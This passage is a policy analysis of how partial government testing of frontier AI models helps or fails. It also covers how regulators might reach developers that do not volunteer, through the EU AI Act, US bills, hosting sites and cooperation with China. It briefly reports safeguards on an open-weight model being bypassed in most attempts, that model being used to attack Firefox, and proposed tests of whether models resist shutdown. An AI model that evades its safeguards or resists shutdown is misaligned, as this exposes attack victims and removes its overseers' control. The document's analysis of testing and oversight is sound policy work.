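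Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws months earlier using a stronger model, but new flaws keep appearing as software changes. With advance notice, software makers can fix old flaws before attackers get a capable model. After that, safety depends more on how fast each new fix reaches users.

Anthropic chose which organisations got early notice through Project Glasswing, and it did not need a government test to decide that Mythos Preview was dangerous. The project is therefore good evidence that defenders can use early notice, but weaker evidence that government testing provides it. A government could add the most by warning organisations that the developer did not select.

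### Risks set by the leader and by the least careful developer

Testing the leading developers is enough for some purposes and nowhere near enough for others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, drew a useful distinction about public goods, which are benefits that everyone in a group shares. Economists had usually assumed that the group gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer added two other cases:

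- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The group gets the largest contribution. If several laboratories look for a cure, one success is enough.
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The group gets the smallest contribution. A chain is only as strong as its worst link.

Warning about a new ability is close to a best-shot good. The ability first appears in the most capable model, and one thorough test of that model can inform every defender. Testing the fifth-best model as well adds little warning. The same is true of dangers that grow with a model's ability, such as the danger that its developer cannot reliably control it, provided the developers of weaker models are not much more careless.

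Protection against misuse is closer to a weakest-link good, because criminals can choose their model. A harmless model with no safeguards does not matter, so the minimum should cover only models that are capable enough:

protection = the weakest safeguards among all models above the danger threshold

Suppose a model needs an ability score of 70 to do a dangerous task. Two tested models score 90 and 80, and their safeguards stop 99% and 95% of harmful requests. An untested model scores 60, and its safeguards stop 5%. Overall protection is 95%, the lower of the two tested models' rates, because the untested model can't do the task. If its developer raises its score to 70, protection drops to 5%, even though the tested models are as safe as before.

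Good safeguards at the leading developers therefore protect the public for as long as the lag lasts. For hacking, part of that time has already passed. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64% of attempts, and Ament and colleagues met no refusals.

Hirshleifer found that people neglect best-shot goods, where only the best contribution counts, more than ordinary public goods, and weakest-link goods less. With a best-shot good, it is tempting to let someone else make that contribution. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory with volunteers in simplified games and found the predicted pattern. Governments could easily treat testing as a best-shot good and rely on UK AISI or CAISI, which works as long as the results reach them.

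The more hopeful half of the theory, that people in a weakest-link situation contribute because they also lose if they let the group down, probably doesn't apply to safeguards. A developer with weak safeguards may lose very little, since most victims of a cyberattack are strangers, and it may attract customers who are tired of refusals.

### Displacement

If testing leads to restrictions on a participant's model, some users may switch to a model that nobody has tested. The benefit of the restriction then depends on how many switch and how much harm they do afterwards:

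harm prevented = B × (1 − d × r)

B is the harm that the restriction stops on the tested model, d is the share of that activity that moves to an untested model, and r is the harm that activity does there relative to the harm it did on the tested model. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Situation | B | d | r | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half move to a much weaker model | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80 |
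| All move to an equally useful model | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Most move to a model that helps them more | 100 | 0.9 | 1.3 | −17 |

The last case is possible because the tested model would have refused some requests even before the restriction, and its developer could have spotted suspicious accounts. A downloaded model has no such monitoring. The value of r also rises as the lag shrinks, so a restriction that worked with an eight-month lag may achieve little with a two-month one.

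No published study appears to have measured how many people moved to untested models because of a test or a restriction. The closest evidence is Mosk's figures on outside researchers who are paid to find flaws in companies' software. Once the firms in Project Glasswing could find more of their own flaws, researchers who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, and were just as likely to stay active. People who earn a living by finding flaws evidently switch to other code when they can find fewer in one place. But these researchers switched because of competition, so the result is weak evidence about whether criminals change models because of a restriction.

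People already have a financial reason to switch to open-weight models. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI's testers paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The difference between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro was far larger, at $12.50 against $0.28. Some users would therefore switch even without government testing, so it would be wrong to count them as displaced by it.

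The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 sent millions of requests elsewhere, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days into it, which makes the displacement hard to measure. A rise in GLM-5.2's use could reflect the shutdown, the launch or both.

Displacement is a stronger argument against restrictions than against testing. If testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it before the planned launch, users have no reason to switch to another model. Restrictions can also cut off people who use a model to protect systems. The June order did this to organisations that were using Mythos 5 to check their own software.

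### A biased picture and false assurance

A government that mostly tests volunteers may conclude that the whole industry resembles them. If five of nine developers take part, and their models refuse 90% of harmful requests while the others' refuse 30%, the average across all nine is 63%, but officials who look only at their own test results will see 90%.

This bias matters more for safeguards than for abilities. Officials who study only the leading firms will overestimate what the average model can do, which at worst makes them prepare too early. They may prepare too late if they overestimate the average safeguard. Participants also choose which models to submit, so officials can get too favourable a view even of the participants' own products.

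CAISI corrects much of the bias by testing Chinese open-weight models after release. But its funding this year is only about $15 million, according to Transformer, so testing a participant's minor update takes staff time that could go to a model nobody has examined.

A related danger is that everyone assumes someone else has done the testing. Leveson describes how a typing error in the flight software's steering data caused the loss of a Titan/Centaur rocket and the Milstar military satellite it was carrying. Each group of developers thought another group was testing the software with the actual flight data, but none was.

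American AI testing has some of the same features, because several agencies share responsibility for it and most results are secret. If UK AISI had wrongly assumed during the September dispute over access that an American test was under way, a model could have reached the public without any government test. A hospital that reads about testing agreements could also reasonably but wrongly conclude that someone had tested the model it uses.

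A public list of tested models would also be an easy remedy for false assurance, provided it gave the exact version tested and what the test covered. Without such a list, an agreement can do harm even if every test is excellent, because people may take fewer precautions than they would with no testing programme.

### Burdens on careful developers

Participants spend staff time on testing and risk delays, while competitors that don't participate avoid both. A participant that postponed a launch for the full 30 days would give up a quarter of a four-month lead, but only an eighth of an eight-month one. If this happened with every model, careful developers would lose customers and money to less careful ones, and might eventually lose their lead. If they did, government tests would also be less useful for forecasting.

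This is a serious objection to slow testing. It is weaker if testers start before the model is finished and report by the planned launch date, as the framework allows. Developers also benefit from taking part, including through free help finding flaws. The largest burden on a participant so far, the June order against Anthropic, does not seem to have resulted from government testing.

### When partial testing helps, does nothing or does harm

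Partial testing helps when the participating developers are ahead, the warning comes with time to spare, and it reaches people who can act on it. For hacking, the first condition mostly held in 2026, and the second held narrowly with a four-month lag. The third is doubtful because the government classifies its cyber benchmarks and shares early access only with selected partners, so a small software company may get no warning until an open-weight model has caught up.

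Biological weapons are a harder case because defenders have no equivalent of a software patch. They may have to develop and stockpile medicines, or get many laboratories to screen their orders. If that took a year, even an eight-month lag would leave defenders 114 days short. Officials could still learn from tests of the leading models that they should have started already, and the tests could help participating developers strengthen their safeguards, but testing alone would not give defenders enough time.

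Testing has no effect if neither the developer nor the defenders act on the results. It also does nothing to prevent a particular kind of misuse if everyone turned away from the tested model uses an untested one of similar ability instead. The test might still reveal a flaw that harms the tested model's ordinary users, as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent did.

Uneven participation does harm when restrictions push people to models that help them more, when careful developers lose their lead because of delays, or when officials and the public relax because of test results that cover only some models. None of these is inevitable, and there isn't good evidence that any of them has happened on a large scale.

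The balance can also change while the testing programme stays the same. Leveson warns about systems in which one part changes and the others do not. Engineers reused navigation software from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5. The new rocket flew a different path and was lost shortly after launch. The first American testing agreements date from 2024, and the hacking lag has shrunk since 2025. If the lag falls below about two and a half months, the same tests of the same companies will no longer give defenders enough time to patch, and governments will need [other ways to reach developers that do not volunteer].

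## Ways to reach developers that do not volunteer

If a developer has not volunteered, a government can put pressure on it through the places where it sells, hosts or publishes its models. This works best on large companies that do business in the United States or Europe, and worst on a Chinese developer that only publishes weights. No existing rule lets CAISI or UK AISI test such a developer's models before release.

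The US government can already pressure American companies informally. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the August framework "voluntary" in name only. But informal pressure has not produced a known agreement with Meta, and it has little influence on companies in Beijing or Hangzhou.

### Government purchasing

In March 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, covering USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and obtain AI products. In *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), NIST promised guidelines for assessing products before deployment and tools for measuring how well they work afterwards. GSA said CAISI would also help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models on real federal work.

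"Deployment" here means an agency starting to use a product, which may happen months after its public launch. A test at that stage can protect the agency but cannot delay the launch. Neither announcement mentions any duty for the companies that sell the models.

The government could buy only from developers that let CAISI test each new frontier model before release. That condition could reach Meta, whose Llama models GSA cleared for agency use in September 2025, and Amazon, which sells cloud computing to much of the government. It would have to cover free models too, since an agency can download Llama without buying anything.

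The condition might not persuade a company that earns little from agencies. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies the first year of their products for $1. The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer were worth up to $200 million each, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing. Amazon has much more federal business to lose.

Governments have mostly used purchasing rules to keep Chinese models out. Besides the American bans on DeepSeek, Australia barred the company's products from federal government devices in February 2025, and Taiwan told its agencies not to use them. These bans protect official data, but they give DeepSeek no reason to submit a model, because a good test result would not lift them.

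If a ban covers only DeepSeek's app, an agency can still run the weights through an American cloud company. A ban on all DeepSeek models needs an exception for testers such as CAISI.

### Market access in the European Union

The European Union has the broadest legal powers now in force. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

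The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Unlike CAISI, the Commission also has a right to be notified once the developer knows it is developing such a model, so the Commission can learn of a model before its release.

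Developers of open-weight models have these duties too. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model has systemic risk, in which case a developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Some important Chinese models fall below the threshold, however. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, times the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the base for the models that CAISI evaluated in 2025:

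6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the EU threshold. Newer Chinese models may have crossed it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of business users, but it must decide model by model.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes this step as reserved for serious cases.

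The AI Office prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues", and no formal use of the new powers seems to have become public. In January 2026 the Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, to open an investigation into X over its Grok tool after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The investigation shows that the Commission is willing to pursue an American company over AI, though in this case it acted only after the harm had occurred.

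A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be a serious threat to Meta, which would owe about $6 billion based on its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. The Commission would struggle to collect anything from a Chinese developer with no European offices or assets. It also cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use its powers widely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cited a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

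### The European code of practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which came out in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

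Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

The code reaches Amazon and Mistral, which have no known agreement with CAISI. xAI signed only part of it, including the chapter most relevant to dangerous abilities.

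The safety chapter often requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators, and they must give the AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release. The office therefore learns about a model mostly from the developer and its chosen evaluators, whereas CAISI can run its own tests weeks before launch. The Act's confidentiality rules also limit what the office can share with American or British testers.

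A developer can avoid the European rules by staying out of the European market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights to the model from people and companies based in the EU. A company that wants European customers would lose a lot of revenue by staying out, but one that gives its weights away would lose little.

### The American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals for compulsory oversight of frontier AI that Congress had at the start of December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

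- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before public release or internal use.
- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has revised since July, sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check developers.

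Any of these laws could reach Meta, which has its offices, staff and most of its assets in the United States. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation was needed to require independent monitors at all companies. The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, which participants can now withhold from testing.

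It is less clear whether the bills would reach a foreign developer that only posts weights online. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the most detailed answer. It covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and its definition of deployment includes making a model available in such commerce for others to copy or modify. A Chinese company that uploads weights for Americans to download would probably fit that description.

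The bill's size thresholds are the larger obstacle. The July text covers a developer only if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, about 30 times the estimate for DeepSeek V3. The developer must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor only if it has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. Continuing outside verification applies only to developers with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. Alibaba might meet these conditions, but a specialist such as Z.ai is much less likely to. The bill also counts only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce", which might exclude what a Chinese company spends in China.

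Officials could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* noted. This is a serious weakness because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a threshold that covers the leading models this year could miss equally dangerous ones later.

Collecting penalties would also be difficult. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. A court could order a company with no American assets to pay, but the government might never collect the money.

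The other two bills would have the same problem. Chinese officials are very unlikely to let American evaluators work inside Z.ai, and Z.ai could publish weights from Beijing without the approval the MONITOR Act requires. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models but does not mention foreign developers.

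A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal was more explicit about open models. It would have banned the release of a covered model, including as open source, unless the developer complied with a testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The developer would also have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Wording this clear would settle whether a foreign upload is illegal, but the government could still enforce the ban only against someone within its reach, usually an American company hosting the model.

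None of the three current bills is likely to help soon. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although Hashim and colleagues report that its emergency powers would start almost immediately.

### Cloud hosts and model-sharing sites

A developer beyond the reach of American law may still depend on American companies to distribute its models. Many businesses use open-weight models through cloud companies, which run them on their own servers. Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud service nine days after the model's release in January 2025, and said it had first evaluated R1 for safety and had its own testers attack it.

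Governments could require tests like these before a cloud company offers a powerful model. The cloud company can also add its own filters and monitoring, but users can avoid them by downloading the weights.

Model-sharing sites could let CAISI test a model before the public gets the weights, even if the developer has no agreement with CAISI. Hugging Face, the American company where many developers publish weights, could keep a very capable new model private for a few weeks while CAISI tested it.

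A compulsory delay at Hugging Face would work only on developers that value its audience enough to wait. Others could release their models elsewhere. A Chinese company, for example, could use ModelScope, a site run by Alibaba, or let users share the files directly between their computers. The delay would be more effective if the other main sites adopted it too, but American and British officials cannot order a Chinese site to do so.

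Hosts can do much less once copies have spread. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download, and copies kept circulating after Meta asked websites to remove them. Sites can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing even one of the model's numbers changes the fingerprint, and people routinely change many of them when they compress or retrain models. Removing a model still discourages casual users and businesses, but it is unlikely to stop a criminal group.

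The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, so governments could also monitor who rents it. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill, which did not become law, proposed an office to oversee advanced chips and rented computing alongside frontier models. Such monitoring might reveal someone retraining a large model, but it would probably miss an ordinary attack. The attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3, for example, probably used too little computing to stand out among a cloud company's customers.

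### Joint tests

Governments can share the work of testing models that are already public. The international network of AI institutes, which includes the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, ran its first joint exercise in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B and compared their results. A later exercise tested open-weight models in ten languages.

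These exercises mainly help institutes measure the same thing in the same way. This matters because Japan's institute got a completely different score for GLM-5.3 after changing three settings. The network has since published a list of good practices and open questions, according to NIST. CAISI is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much a model helps someone do a task beyond the help they could get without it.

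If institutes used common methods, one could test a new Chinese model while another tested an American or European one, and each could rely on the other's results. CAISI and UK AISI already have a memorandum on sharing research and testing, according to Transformer. Sharing the work would let a small body like CAISI cover more models, but usually wouldn't let it get access to them earlier.

### Proposals for testing with China

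Only cooperation with China seems likely to give foreign testers regular information about Chinese models before release. China is not in the international network. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but no known agreement lets either country test the other's unreleased models.

Scientists from both countries have proposed going further. At a September 2024 meeting in Venice, members of the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross agreed red lines. They also wanted countries to work together on ways to verify such claims.

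As a modest first step, the United States and China could each run the same tests on their own developers' models and exchange the results. Neither would have to share model weights or classified questions. Either government could lie about its results, but the United States could check many of China's by repeating the tests after the weights were released. China could not check closed American models as thoroughly, so it would probably want something in return.

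Hacking would be a difficult first subject, because each government's results could reveal what it might do to the other. Tests of whether a model resists being shut down would be easier to share, since neither government wants a model it cannot control.

Technology might eventually make direct testing more acceptable. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to analyse data without seeing it. In principle, a tester could use such tools to question a model without showing the questions to the developer or seeing the model's weights. This would reduce the risk of leaks on both sides, but both would have to trust the equipment.

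### A pause before the weights

A simpler request is that developers of open-weight models offer each powerful model on their own servers for a while before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this for about two weeks with GLM-5.3. A 30-day delay would give CAISI time for a full assessment and about a week to act on the findings.

The pause could earn the developer money, because no other company could sell access to the model in the meantime. That makes it easier to accept than a delay to the whole launch. But people could still misuse the hosted version, and testers would need special access to examine the model without the developer's filters. The developer could still publish the weights on schedule, whatever the testers found.

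### The case against burdens on open models

Supporters of open-weight models argue that regulators should ask how much danger a new model adds, given what people can already do with search engines, books and existing models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) called this added danger "marginal risk" in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and found that most studies of misuse had not measured it. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency concluded that there was not enough evidence to restrict open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

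They also point to the benefits of openness. Researchers can inspect an open-weight model, hospitals can run it without sending out patients' data, and small companies can build on it without depending on a few large ones. A university or start-up may not be able to afford the lawyers and testers that a large company has. No developer can supervise everyone who downloads its model, so a rule that made it responsible for every later use would in effect ban open release.

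A further objection is that some users would switch to Chinese models if Mistral and Amazon had to wait for tests while Z.ai did not.

Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but it changes as models improve. GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, so it gave attackers something that the previous downloadable model did not. Nobody could have learned this without testing the new model. Developers also cannot recall weights once they are released, which is a reason to test an open-weight model earlier than a closed one.

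The burden on developers depends largely on how a rule is designed. A threshold based on a model's capabilities could exempt universities and most start-ups. A rule can require developers to test a model before release, including a version that testers have retrained for harmful tasks, without making developers responsible for everything users do later. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss and still released the model.

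The objection about Chinese competition is harder to answer. Short tests that run alongside the developer's own preparations would put Western companies at little disadvantage, but a long mandatory delay would be difficult to justify while equally capable Chinese open-weight models were available without one.

### Which developers each measure can reach

The table shows how far each measure could reach. Stricter purchasing conditions, the American bills, delays at sharing sites and an exchange of results with China are still only possibilities.

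| Measure | American developer of closed models | Western developer of open-weight models | Chinese developer that publishes weights | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access as a condition of federal contracts | Strong if it has much federal business | Strong for Amazon, weak for Mistral | None | Before release |
| Bans on official devices | Can cost it sales, but produces no test | Same | Protects agencies, but produces no test | Usually after release |
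| EU AI Act | Strong if it wants European customers | Strong above the systemic-risk threshold | Applies in law above the threshold, but hard to enforce | Notification during development |
| Proposed American laws | Strong | Strong for large American companies | Weak, except through American hosts | Before release |
| Tests by cloud hosts | Limited to models it offers through other companies | Covers the hosted version | Covers the hosted version | Before the host offers the model |
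| Delay at model-sharing sites | None, as it publishes no weights | Works if it uploads there first | Easy to avoid through Chinese sites | Before public download |
| Joint tests of public models | Through the public interface | Full access to the weights | Full access to the weights | Day of release |
| Exchange of results with China | Possible if the US government has tested the model | Same for American developers | Possible if the Chinese government agrees | Before release |
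| Pause before publishing weights | Not relevant | Works if the developer agrees | Works if the developer agrees | Between hosted launch and download |
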